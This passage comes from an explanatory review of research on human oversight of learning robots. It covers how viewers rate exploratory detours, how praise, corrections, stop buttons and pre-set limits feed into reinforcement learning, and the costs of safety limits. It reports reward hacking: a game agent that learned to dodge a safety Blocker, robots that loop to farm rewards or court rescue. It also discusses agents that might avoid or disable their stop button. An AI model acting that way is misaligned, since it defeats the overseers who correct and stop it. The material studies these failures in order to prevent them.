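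Viewers rated the robot slightly more competent when its detour turned out to be useful. In the second experiment, again with 72 people, one version ended with the user requesting the box that Kuri had just checked. This robot scored 3.79 for competence, compared with 3.56 for the same detour without the request and 4.27 for the direct robot. A detour to a rubbish bin scored 3.82, but only 13 people mentioned the bin, so many of the others may not have noticed that the robot had left its task.

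The third experiment tested whether Kuri could repair the damage by talking. Its 120 participants gave these competence ratings:

| What the robot did | Competence (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Went straight to the requested box | 4.36 |
| Made a detour and did not mention it | 3.42 |
| Also reported what was in the extra box | 3.53 |
| Said it had checked the extra box because it was curious | 3.58 |
| Said it had thought the information would be useful | 3.76 |

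Reporting the contents did not reliably improve ratings compared with saying nothing. Both explanations did, but even the more effective one recovered only about a third of the loss. The other, "I was curious", helped about half as much, although it described the reward model more accurately. In that model, the robot earns its bonus because the contents are unknown, whether or not anyone needs the information. A manufacturer that chose explanations by their effect on ratings would therefore pick the less accurate one.

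*Making Robot Behaviors Automatically Transparent* (Walker, 2025), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Washington, presents the same three experiments as evidence that learning robots need transparency. It concludes that designers can make exploration look like curiosity rather than incompetence or malfunction. The ratings support the claim about curiosity. But viewers saw every robot that made a detour as less competent than the direct one, even when the robot explained itself, so the conclusion overstates the contrast with incompetence. Walker also suggests that people might accept exploration more readily while a robot has no assigned task. This seems likely, since nobody would be waiting for an answer, but the experiments did not test it.

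### A learning robot that people rated higher

*Providing a Robot with Learning Abilities Improves its Perception by Users* (Senft, Baxter and colleagues, 2016), a small study at Plymouth University, suggests the opposite. Ten members of a robotics research group supervised a robot that was coaching a "child", a second robot that sorted pictures of faces into happy and sad. The coaching robot kept suggesting what to do next, such as giving feedback, prompting the child or waiting, and the supervisor could let the suggestion go ahead or choose another action. Everyone spent ten minutes with a version that learned from the interaction and ten with a version that made random suggestions.

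Eight of the ten said the learning robot was better able to do the task, and six preferred supervising it. If all ten had answered by tossing a coin, at least eight would have picked the learning robot about 5% of the time, and at least six about 38% of the time. This is some evidence that people think the learning robot is more able, but very little evidence that they prefer supervising it.

The paper's most striking claim, that people rate a learning robot higher even if it performs worse, rests on three people. Five participants used the learning robot first, and four of them got a better result in their second session, with the random robot. Three of those four still said the learning robot was more capable. But by the second session they had practised for ten minutes with a crowded interface under time pressure, so practice may explain the improvement. If so, they were right not to credit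 the random robot. Session order also mattered across the whole group, as seven of the ten participants rated whichever robot came second as more capable.

Random suggestions are also a weak comparison, because a robot with a sensible fixed policy might have beaten them just as easily without learning. Senft and colleagues had already found that the learning robot needed fewer interventions to reach a similar performance, and they suggest that this could explain the ratings. The robot suggested whichever action its network rated highest, so its bad suggestions came from incomplete learning rather than the kind of exploration Kuri appeared to do.

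That may be why the two studies disagree. Supervisors in Plymouth felt the benefit of the robot's learning within ten minutes, because they had less to correct. Kuri's viewers saw exploration take time and, in most versions, produce no benefit. If this explanation is right, people may judge robots that learn by the results they experience, rather than having a general liking or dislike for them.

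### Errors at a coffee machine

In the studies so far, nobody depended on the robot for anything. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (*Signal or 'Noise'*, 2026) put a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks, with no barrier around it and no experimenter standing by. They recorded 39 complete interactions with 49 people, some alone and some in groups of up to seven. The robot made 43 errors, and people reacted to 42 of them.

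The robot followed a fixed program and was not learning, so its errors were not exploratory. The researchers had programmed it to fail at random in four ways, such as forgetting the coffee capsule or not pressing the button, and it also made unplanned errors. But the customers, like the owner of the cleaning robot, could not see what caused an error, so their immediate reactions should carry over reasonably well to a learning robot.

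The 98% figure needs some care because it includes any visible or audible response, even a smile. People smiled at 60% of the errors, but they also smiled in 62% of the interactions at moments when nothing had gone wrong. They physically helped the robot after 44% of the errors and grimaced after 21%, and they did neither at other times. The average reaction came almost 19 seconds after the error first became visible, although the delays varied widely. A learning robot may have made several more moves by then, so the response could easily seem to refer to the wrong one.

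Thirteen interactions included more than one error. In nine of these, people stepped in to help the robot, and in six they disengaged by looking at a phone, reading the consent forms or walking away. In at least two, people did both. In seven of the thirteen, people spoke more negatively. Some predicted the next mistake, and one called the robot a little stupid.

It is less certain how far this pattern applies to a learning robot. The coffee robot made at most one planned error per cup and fixed those errors itself, although some of its unplanned errors left customers with plain water instead of coffee. A robot early in its training may fail much more often and recover less often, which could make people step in or give up sooner. It may also improve, which the coffee robot could not do.

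People do seem to notice some kinds of improvement. Three of the seven people who came back reacted when the robot succeeded at a step it had previously failed, such as picking up the capsule. They remembered the exact step and watched for it. Hilpert and colleagues' observers, by contrast, overlooked gradual improvement. Together, these findings suggest that people notice progress more easily when the robot corrects one memorable failure than when it improves through many small changes.

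Customers also saw errors where there were none. The robot took two cups at once so that the drink would not burn anyone's hand, and it gripped them tightly to avoid dropping them, but some people thought both were mistakes. Others tried to help, did it wrong, and blamed the robot for the result. A learning robot could make a similar mistake and lower its rating of a good move because somebody had shifted the cup.

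### Which failures people forgive

The kind of failure matters as well as the number. In an online experiment, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, had 326 people bet two dollars at a time on either a robot arm or the toss of a coin. The arm was supposed to put a plastic water bottle in the bin. The researchers combined each bet with the person's confidence in it to get a score from −5 (certain of the coin) to 5 (certain of the robot). They then measured how the score changed after a video of one attempt:

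| What the robot did | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Failed to open its gripper and pushed the bottle | −3.40 |
| Froze for 15 seconds and gave up | −2.46 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.19 |

Viewers were harshest on visible fumbling and mildest on smooth movements towards the wrong result. Of those who saw the thermos go into the bin, 42% thought the robot had succeeded. With about 30 people per video, though, the evidence that viewers judged the kinds of failure differently is weak by the researchers' own statistical standard.

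This robot was not learning either, because a person was secretly operating it, but the same reactions would be a problem with a robot that was. A clumsy grasp may be an experiment that the robot will soon abandon, whereas a robot that confidently throws away a thermos may well be exploiting a bad policy, which most needs correction. If people react the same way at home, they will worry most about some failures that the robot would correct on its own and overlook some that it would not.

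When the robot failed and then succeeded within the same video, viewers rated it about as highly as if it had never failed. After everyone had watched two more successes, 95% bet on the robot with at least moderate confidence, although those whose first video had shown only a failure remained slightly more cautious. These results are encouraging for a robot that fails once or twice before it succeeds, but one that learns by trial and error may fail many more times, and Violette and colleagues doubt that people would still see it as highly reliable. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a study of construction-style tasks, found that people's willingness to rely on the robot fell after as few as two errors. Reactions also depended on prior attitudes, with optimists accepting a single failure as normal and pessimists wanting to see the robot correct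 itself.

### When the observer can step in

Most of this evidence comes from people watching screens, where a failure breaks nothing they own and they can do nothing about it. Hilpert and colleagues chose this design deliberately, because someone who teaches a robot also changes its behaviour, which makes it hard to separate what the person understood from what they caused. Their study of 34 observers, 26 of them men, therefore shows only how people interpret a learning robot when they have no responsibility for it.

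Responsibility for a robot's learning may make people more patient with it. Chi and Malle (2024) tested how teaching a robot interactively affects trust in it, and their title states the result: *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*. In earlier work, *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* (2023), they found that teachers respond to a robot's overall progress as well as its latest performance. Someone who sees only a 30-second clip lacks the evidence of progress that a teacher gets from watching the robot improve over an hour.

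People who can stop the robot may also see less of that evidence, because stopping it after a mistake keeps them from seeing what it would have done next. Violette and colleagues point out that a person who sees the arm pick up the stapler may stop it there. In their videos, the robot sometimes went on to put the bottle in the bin, and viewers who saw this forgave the earlier mistake.

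## How users guide, correct and stop a robot that is still learning

A person can control a learning robot in four ways: by stopping it, correcting it, guiding it, or setting limits before it starts. These enter the learning algorithm at different points, so using them well takes different knowledge:

| Power | How it enters the learning | What the person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Cuts off an action before its results appear; some systems also record a penalty | Whether harm is close, and how the robot records a stop |
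| Correcting | Replaces the robot's action with the person's and stores the result as experience | A better action that the robot can also perform |
| Guiding | Adds to the reward, or changes which action the robot tries next | What the robot is considering, and how it interprets praise |
| Setting limits | Removes actions from the set the robot can try | Which results are unacceptable, and roughly where good solutions lie |

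In *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, Baraka, Idrees and colleagues (2025) divide teaching signals into demonstrations, corrections, evaluations and rankings. Their list leaves out the stop button because it covers only what a teacher can tell a robot. They point out that a teacher has to find an error before correcting it, that evaluations are easy to give but often too vague to act on, and that two people may judge the same action differently. Under their definition of the field, the person must change what the robot does, and the robot's behaviour must change what the person tells it.

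### Praise in Sophie's Kitchen

Rewarding the robot seems the simplest kind of guidance, since it already learns from numerical rewards. *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, 2006) tested this with Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game in which 18 people taught a virtual robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Sophie used Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.3. Players dragged the mouse up to give a reward or down to give a punishment, on a scale from −1 to 1. They could attach this feedback to an object, such as the bowl, but the algorithm ignored the object and applied all feedback to Sophie's latest action.

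The instructions described these messages as feedback, but 15 of the 18 players rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf where it started, apparently because they wanted Sophie to pick it up next. If Sophie had just made the useless move of putting the eggs back on the shelf, a reward of 1 meant to suggest picking up the bowl would instead raise the Q-value of putting the eggs back from 0 to about 0.3.

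Thomaz then gave players a separate way to point out an object. These suggestions affect what Sophie tries next without rewarding what it has just done. Sophie learned better with the extra channel, whether the trainers were experts or ordinary players.

Players also gave more praise than blame, with 69.8% of their messages positive on average. Most already favoured praise in the first quarter of the session, before Sophie had learned much, so good performance does not explain the imbalance. Some said they thought positive feedback would work better. Q-learning treats punishment as negative reward, but players seem not to have meant the two as simple opposites. In a later version, Sophie responded to blame by undoing its last action where it could, which made learning more efficient.

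Players sent more messages as the session went on, at least over the first three quarters, although Thomaz had expected fewer as the novelty wore off. Several explained that they had noticed their feedback was helping. They also stopped attaching rewards to objects after correctly concluding that it made no difference. People can evidently work out some of a robot's learning rule by using the robot, although these players already had some experience with machine learning, which they rated at 3.7 out of 7 on average.

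In a follow-up experiment, Sophie looked at objects before choosing an action. Players who saw this gave less guidance than other players when Sophie had few actions to choose from, and more when it had many, with the dividing line at three. This is good evidence that transparency can improve control, because the gaze led people to help where help could make more difference. But Thomaz measured uncertainty by the number of choices, and a robot may be more certain about a choice among ten actions than about a choice between two. The experiment therefore doesn't show that gaze can reveal how reliable the Q-values are.

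### How praise creates a loop

Even someone who rewards only correct actions can teach a robot the wrong thing. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, give the example of a dog whose owner wants it to walk along a path to the house and gives it a biscuit for every step in the right direction. The dog will reach the house if it takes the biscuit to mean "correct", but if it wants as many biscuits as possible, it will keep going back so that it can earn more by walking forward again.

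A robot with the cleaning robot's discount factor of 0.95 would do the same. Suppose it is three moves from its charger, its owner gives it a reward of 1 for each move closer and nothing for moving away, and the run ends when it reaches the charger. Going straight there is worth 1 + 0.95 + 0.9025, or about 2.85. Shuttling forever between the first two positions earns 1 on every second move, for a total worth of 1 / (1 − 0.9025), or about 10.3. A robot that shuttles has learned correctly from these rewards, but it looks broken to its owner.

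The owner can stop the robot from looping by rewarding only arrival at the charger. Punishing every backward move also works, but in this example only if the punishment exceeds about 0.85. With a mild punishment of 0.2, the robot would still benefit from looping.

Ho and colleagues ran three sets of experiments to test whether people avoid such loops, as they should if they think the learner tries to accumulate rewards. Participants taught virtual dogs, including some that improved over time and some that ran real learning algorithms. The participants showed a strong bias towards using rewards to signal which actions were correct, even though this can produce loops.

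One remedy is to build a learner that interprets rewards this way. Ho and colleagues describe one that considers every policy the teacher might have in mind and calculates how well each explains the feedback so far. If it assumes that teachers praise correct moves nine times in ten and wrong moves one time in ten, a single reward makes the policies that include the move nine times as likely relative to the others. Further rewards for the same move only confirm that it is right, so they give the learner no reason to go back and repeat it.

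### Praise that depends on what the robot did before

People judge an action partly by what the learner usually does, whereas this remedy assumes that a correct action stays correct. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. The dog's first two runs were bad, alright or good, depending on the group. On the third run, every dog took the alright route, which avoided the forbidden cells but was longer than necessary. Participants rated the first step of that run from −50 to 50. The average rating was 9.8 after bad runs, −18.3 after alright ones and −10.8 after good ones.

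A trainer may praise a move while a robot is doing badly and punish the same move once it has improved, so a robot that treats feedback as a fixed reward would get contradictory signals. MacGlashan and colleagues propose treating feedback as an estimate of the *advantage*, which is the value of an action minus the value of what the learner normally does. Suppose the bad route is worth 0.2, the alright route 0.5 and the best route 0.9. Feedback on the alright route should be +0.3 if the learner usually takes the bad route, and −0.4 if it usually takes the best. Their algorithm, COACH, uses this feedback directly to make the action more or less likely, without estimating Q-values. They used it to train five behaviours on a small wheeled robot.

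The advantage explains participants' praise for the formerly bad dog better than it explains their other feedback. A dog that was alright and stayed alright has an advantage of zero, but participants gave it the harshest average rating. They may have been punishing it for failing to improve. The theory also has weaknesses. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can perform suboptimally even when the feedback is the advantage, and proved that a modified version converges.

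MacGlashan and colleagues note that to give exact advantages (how much better or worse an action is than the learner's current policy), a trainer would have to look inside the learner. In practice, the trainer has to infer the policy from the learner's actions, which is hard when a robot is exploring. Suppose a robot can take a best, an alright or a bad route, and normally takes the best one but has just tried the bad one twice. A trainer who thinks the bad route is the robot's habit will praise the alright route with +0.3, when the right feedback is a criticism of −0.4.

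Deliberate feedback also usually arrives 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late. The wheeled robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it had made 6 to 24 more decisions by then. COACH compensates by crediting feedback to an action a fixed number of steps earlier. This would not help with spontaneous reactions like those of the coffee-machine customers, which came much later.

### What a robot learns from being stopped

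Stopping a robot can also change its policy, even though it seems to require no understanding of how the robot learns. Suppose a robot's owner leads it out of the bedroom while it is exploring, and it is now back in the hallway, choosing between the bedroom and the living room. Going to the living room has a Q-value of 0.5. Entering the bedroom earns no immediate reward, but the best action there, continuing to explore, has a Q-value of 0.8. Following the owner out has a Q-value of only 0.1.

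Q-learning values the move into the bedroom by the best action available there, whatever happens next, which gives 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. A closely related method called Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes next. Its update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

where *a′* is that next action. (The name lists the ingredients: state, action, reward, state, action.) If the owner leads the robot out, *a′* is following the owner, and the new estimate is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. If the values inside the bedroom stay the same, the two methods settle on these values for entering it:

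| How often the owner leads the robot out | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Half the time | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Always | 0.76 | 0.10 |

Once the owner interrupts more than about 39% of visits, the Sarsa robot prefers the living room. It has learned to stay out of the bedroom even though nothing bad ever happened there.

Whether this is a mistake depends on why the owner removed the robot. Sarsa's estimate is accurate for a house where somebody keeps removing the robot. If the owner wanted it to stay out of the bedroom, Sarsa achieves that without further instruction. Q-learning gives the better result if the owner only wanted to go to bed or thought the robot was lost.

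In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong considered the risk that a learner might come to avoid interruptions because they reduce its reward, and in the extreme case disable its own stop button. They call a learner safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it eventually learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it. Such a robot has no incentive to avoid the button or to seek it out. They proved that Q-learning already has this property and that Sarsa has it after a small change.

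The proof for Q-learning assumes that the number of states is finite and that interruptions leave the robot enough chances to keep trying every action. An owner who removes the robot from the bedroom every time breaks the second condition. The robot never gets to explore there, so the 0.8 remains a guess. The same problem arises if someone always stops the cleaning robot just before it hits the vase. If the software discards the interrupted moves, the Q-value stays at zero however often this happens, so the robot doesn't learn to avoid the vase and the person has to keep intervening.

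The protection also depends on how the software records the interruption. Orseau and Armstrong treat it as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour. If the software instead records that the robot tried to explore and ended up in the living room, even Q-learning will lower the value of exploring, from 0.8 towards 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.48. If it treats the stop as the end of the run, with no later reward, the value falls towards zero. Some systems deliberately penalise the robot, such as RLIF, which Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) describe in *Q-OIL*. It gives a negative reward to whatever came just before a person stepped in. Pressing the same red button could therefore have no effect on what the robot learns, teach it that an action led to little or no reward, or penalise the action, and the robot's manual ought to make clear which.

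### Taking over the controls

Somebody who takes over from the robot supplies the better action as well as ending the bad one. The best-known system for learning from such corrections on real robots is HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) present in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. A correction passes through it as follows:

1. Before training, an operator steers the arm through successes and failures for about five minutes. A small network learns from the camera images to tell them apart, and its verdict becomes the reward: 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise.
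2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a store of human examples.
3. The robot starts practising. The operator watches, holding a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves the arm in three dimensions. When the operator pushes it, their action replaces the robot's.
4. The system saves the operator's actions and their results in two places, the store of human examples and a general store of practice. The robot's own actions go only into the general store.
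5. A learning program keeps drawing batches of experience, half from each store, and uses them to update the value estimates and the policy. It regularly sends the new policy to the robot.

Drawing half of each batch from the smaller store gives human actions extra weight. If that store holds 2,000 steps and the general store holds 20,000, the program will replay each human correction eleven times as often as one of the robot's own moves. In HIL-SERL, the value of a correction still depends on the reward, so the robot can abandon a human technique when it finds a faster one. As in Q-learning, the update uses the action the current policy would take next, so the operator's next action does not count directly against the robot's last one.

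Luo and colleagues trained robots to insert memory cards, assemble a shelf and fit a timing belt, among other tasks. Every trained policy succeeded in all of its final trials, usually 100 per task. Most took 1 to 2.5 hours to train, but the one for the timing belt took 6. Policies that imitated a similar number of human corrections succeeded 49.7% of the time on average and were slower.

In a comparison on three tasks, the researchers replaced the corrections with about ten times as many demonstrations. Success fell to 48% on the memory card task and to zero on a car dashboard task, but stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan. Corrections therefore matter most when the robot has to keep adjusting to small errors. In some tasks they are impossible. For example, one robot learned to whip a block out of a Jenga tower, a movement nobody could have corrected midway.

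All this requires an operator who watches for the whole session, resets the scene when necessary, and knows when to leave the robot alone. The operator intervenes often at first and hardly at all by the end. Luo and colleagues found that the policy improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. They warn against taking over for long stretches and completing the task for the robot, because this makes the value estimates too high and the training unstable.

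A robot can overestimate the value of its own bad actions when an operator rescues it, because value spreads from later actions to earlier ones. If the robot grips a plug badly and the operator takes over and inserts it, the reward raises the value of the operator's actions and then of the bad grip before them. The grip's higher value would be accurate if the robot could do what the operator did, but it can't yet. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) criticises existing methods for treating all the steps in a rescued success alike.

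Q-OIL, a system built by Teegavarapu and colleagues, is perhaps the most convincing way so far for a robot to learn from a person's interventions without also learning to cause them. It gives the robot a bonus for actions that a person chose, which encourages it to explore in that direction. With ordinary value estimates, the bonus would also raise the value of the mistakes that led the person to intervene, and the robot could learn to get into trouble in order to be rescued. Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two sets of estimates. The first contains only the task reward. The second adds the bonus for the current action but takes the value of everything afterwards from the first, so the bonus never affects the value of earlier actions. As people intervene less, the bonus fades from the training data.

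Teegavarapu and colleagues used it to improve vision-language-action models on a robot with two arms. In one task, the robot had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. It succeeded in 50% of 30 attempts, compared with none for a strong alternative that combined reinforcement learning with imitation of the corrections. The operator took over 17 times during training, compared with 36 for the alternative, and controlled the robot for 18.1% of the steps, compared with 25.2%. When pouring coffee beans, the robot succeeded in 70% of attempts, compared with 30% for the alternative, but with only ten attempts each, that difference could easily be luck.

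Another approach has software make some of the interventions. *UniIntervene* (2026) steps in when the estimated value of the robot's situation drops, which could hinder exploration because an exploring robot tries actions that it currently rates lower. It reports 57% less human intervention than HIL-SERL on five tasks, with average success 8.6% higher. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), also learns when to hand control back to the robot, and keeps a human override as a separate safety layer.

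### Interrupting useful exploration

People have the same difficulty, because an exploring robot often looks as if it is making no progress. Before building Q-OIL, Teegavarapu and colleagues studied when and how people intervene. Eight participants, all of whom had operated robots remotely before, supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks. The researchers separately trained an expert policy for each task and used its value estimates to judge both the robot's moves and the human corrections.

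Participants tended to take over when the robot had made little progress over the preceding steps, which fits the finding in *Can you see how I learn?* that observers nearly always assume a robot is pursuing its task. The robot's last action before a takeover was, on average, hardly worse than its actions at other times. But a model that predicted a takeover whenever progress stalled was right only 17.5% of the time, compared with 8.4% for random guesses at the same overall rate. Participants were instructed to intervene when they thought progress was insufficient, so the study cannot show what people would do without that instruction.

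Many of the corrections were poor. By the expert's estimates, a typical human action during a takeover implied a route to the goal about three times as long as necessary, compared with about twice as long when the same kind of people gave demonstrations from the start. In 30.1% of takeovers, the arm ended up further from success than when the person took control. The human action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of cases, depending on the participant.

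Some corrections were reasonable but pulled the robot towards a different solution. For example, an object may be equally easy to grasp from the left or the right. A person who cannot see that the robot is gradually learning to approach from the left may keep steering it to the right. A robot that learns a mix of the two approaches may miss the object.

These results show that people often intervene without helping the robot, but they do not show that people interrupt useful exploration. The researchers measured progress towards the goal, and an action that makes no progress can still teach the robot a great deal. Researchers could directly test whether interruptions reduce learning by training two copies of the same robot, letting people interrupt one of them during moves known to be exploratory, and comparing what the copies learned. No published experiment appears to have done this.

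Indirect evidence suggests that intervening can hinder learning. Luo and colleagues advise leaving the robot alone between specific corrections, based on long experience, though they did not test this separately. When four other people supervised simulated robots in the Q-OIL study, HIL-SERL's method failed to learn within 8,000 to 12,000 steps. This may be partly because they intervened less skilfully than Luo and colleagues' operators, but the training was also short. However, a robot without any help may explore for hours and find nothing. HIL-SERL never succeeded at any of three tasks without demonstrations and corrections. The person at the controls usually can't tell whether an intervention will save time by ending a hopeless attempt or waste it by ending an informative one.

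### Setting limits in advance

A person who sets limits beforehand does not have to make that judgement while the robot is moving. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) turned a person's split-second decisions into a permanent limit, a forerunner of today's automatic safety filters. They worked with software agents learning three Atari video games and defined certain events as catastrophic, such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. For about four and a half hours, a person watched a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. A separate neural network, the Blocker, learned from these decisions and then permanently replaced the person.

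The penalty solves the problem of the rescued vase, because the agent learns from the attempt without carrying it out. In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without any catastrophes. In Road Runner, the Blocker reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An earlier version failed after 16 million frames. The agent could score more by dying and repeating the first level, and it learned to wait to be killed in a corner of the screen where the Blocker didn't recognise the danger.

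Saunders and colleagues also tried penalties without blocking, and those agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this happened because the agent kept forgetting to avoid the forbidden move. As it went on learning, its probability of choosing that move drifted between one in a billion and 30%. A robot that has avoided the vase for weeks may therefore still need the limit.

The more careful a robot already is, the longer a person has to watch it to collect enough examples to train a Blocker. In Pong, the Blocker needed 120 examples of attempted catastrophes, and the person needed 0.8 seconds per observation. At first, one observation in 166 was such an attempt, which works out to about 4.4 hours of watching. Once the agent had learned to avoid the danger, only about one observation in 100,000 was an attempt, and collecting 120 examples would have taken about 110 days.

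People can avoid this wait by writing down the robot's limits. *From Pretraining to Proficiency* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in PARTS, a system for improving a robot that can already do most of a long task. People first watch the robot and identify the steps where it fails. For each step, they write a "contract" that specifies where an attempt may start, which movements the robot may change and by how much, what counts as success, and when to give up.

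In one task, sorting Lego bricks, the robot kept dropping small bricks because it had learned on larger ones and didn't close its gripper far enough. The contract for this step lets the robot change only how far the gripper opens, and by no more than half its range. An attempt succeeds if the robot lifts the brick at least five centimetres and holds it for a second. Coding agents turn the contract into programs that start each attempt, score it and, where possible, reset the scene. The original policy handles everything else and stays unchanged.

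With 17 minutes of practice, the share of Lego bricks sorted in time rose from 54% to 82%. With 29 minutes, success at unplugging a cable and plugging it in elsewhere rose from 50% to 95% over 20 attempts. Putting two earbuds into their case remained hard. Su and colleagues report that the two-armed robot's average rose from 32% to 61%, evidently counting both the earbud and Lego tasks. If so, earbud success rose from 10% to 40%.

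Nobody took over the controls during practice, but people still wrote the contracts, demonstrated the difficult steps, checked the programs' decisions, judged the earbud attempts, and retrieved earbuds from the floor. They also recorded 100 demonstrations of the cable task before any of this began. PARTS replaces constant attention with preparation, which requires someone who can tell which step is failing and which movement is causing the failure. A householder might well notice that the robot drops small bricks without realising that the gripper is the problem.

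Narrow limits on what a robot can change also protect what already works. In the cable task, another method could adjust the whole policy, and with the same practice time its success rate fell from 50% to 20%, partly because it got worse at unplugging the cable. But the Lego robot can only learn to grip differently, so if a brick lies against the wall of a box and the arm needs to approach from another side, the robot can't learn to do that within its limits.

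## Safety limits on errors and what they cost the learner

Any limit on a learning robot, like the one on the Lego robot's movements, can cost it something useful, because it rules out attempts that the robot might have learned from. The argument that safety and learning conflict has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A robot that does not already know the results of its actions has to try some of them to find out.
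2. Some of these attempts fail.
3. Near people, some failures are unacceptable.
4. So either people restrict what the robot tries, and it learns less, or its knowledge has to come from somewhere other than its own attempts.

### The price of one broken vase in 300 runs

The conflict can be severe even for the cleaning robot. Suppose its route includes ten steps beside vases, and somebody replaces any vase that breaks. Each of these steps carries the same 0.025 risk as before of a random move into the vase. The chance of at least one breakage in a run is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%, so about 67 of 300 training runs will include a broken vase. Random moves alone account for these breakages. There would be more early in training, when the robot's highest-rated move can also lead into a vase.

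Suppose the owner will accept a breakage in only one run out of 300. If the robot can meet this limit only by making fewer random moves, the risk per step has to fall to about 0.00033, so the robot must make random moves about 1/75 as often. In 300 runs of fourteen moves each, it would make about 6 random moves instead of 420, which is very little exploration for a table of 1,024 Q-values.

A robot that knows where the vases are can avoid them without exploring less. It excludes moves into vases from its random choices and still explores on one move in ten. A camera that misses the vase on one pass in 75 would be good enough, provided that the misses are independent. In practice they may not be, since a camera that cannot see a glass vase today will probably not see it tomorrow.

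### How well the premises hold

*A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* states a strict version of the first premise, in which a robot that learns without a model of its surroundings cannot avoid a destructive action unless it has already tried that action or a similar one. The exception for similar actions is important because a robot that recognises vases might need only one accident. The cleaning robot's table stores the sixteen ways of hitting one vase as unrelated entries, so the robot has to hit the vase sixteen times to correct them all.

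In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) calculated how many tries a robot needs to identify a dangerous action without any such generalisation. If an action does damage with probability μ, the robot needs 1/μ tries on average. It needs only one try to identify a move that always breaks a vase, but an average of fifty for a move that tips it over one time in fifty. If the robot permanently gives up an action after its first accident, each dangerous action causes exactly one accident, which might be tolerable for cheap vases but not for injuries.

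How much a robot has to experiment also depends on how well it has to perform. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that an agent guaranteed to end up acting optimally in any computable environment will eventually either destroy itself or lose the ability to destroy itself, which they regard as incapacitation. Such an agent can never stop experimenting, because something it has neglected might yield more reward. The proof assumes that no course of action yields nearly the maximum reward forever. A household robot doesn't need such a strong guarantee, because its designers can rule out most environments in advance and accept a good route instead of the best one.

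The second premise is hard to dispute, but it covers very different kinds of failure. Much of the theory of exploration assumes that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that the robot can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. This is nearly true when a robot moves cubes on a table, but not when it moves around a room with vases, which it could break. Deciding which failures are unacceptable, the subject of the third premise, is up to the people affected and partly a matter of law.

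*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) formally models an agent that faces a series of situations and, in each one, either acts or asks a mentor to show it what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities. A high average probability isn't enough, because an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

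Their first result supports the argument. In the worst case, an agent either keeps asking for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. The second result is more hopeful. If the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn when mistakes are harmless, the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor shrinks towards zero over time, and so does the rate at which it asks. This requires advice to carry over between similar situations:

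$$\big|\,\mu(x,\pi(x)) - \mu(x,\pi(x'))\,\big| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

Here μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, π(x) is the mentor's action in situation *x*, and *L* is a constant. The inequality limits how much μ can fall if the agent uses the mentor's advice for *x′* in situation *x*. The more alike the situations are, the less μ can fall. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this approach to environments in which actions have permanent effects.

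So the knowledge has to come from elsewhere, but the robot may need less and less help. These results describe the long run, so an owner can't use them to predict how many questions the robot will ask in the first week.

### Four kinds of limit

Researchers have several ways to write a safety limit into the learning problem, and they guarantee different things:

| Limit | What it guarantees | What has to be true |
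|---|---|---|
| Budget for expected cost | On average, the finished policy does no more harm than the budget allows | The robot can measure the harm, and training has found a policy within the budget |
| Ability to return | Whenever someone recalls the robot, it can get home with at least a chosen probability | Its beliefs about its surroundings are sound |
| Safety filter | The robot stays within a set of safe states | It starts in that set, the filter's model is right, and the fallback works in time |
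| Learned safety measure | Nothing until the measure is accurate; after that, it identifies the actions that avoid failure | The robot has tried enough actions, including some that failed |

### A budget for harm

In a *constrained Markov decision process*, the robot receives a cost as well as a reward after each action. It looks for the policy that earns the most reward while keeping the expected cost within a budget. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a definition that amounts to

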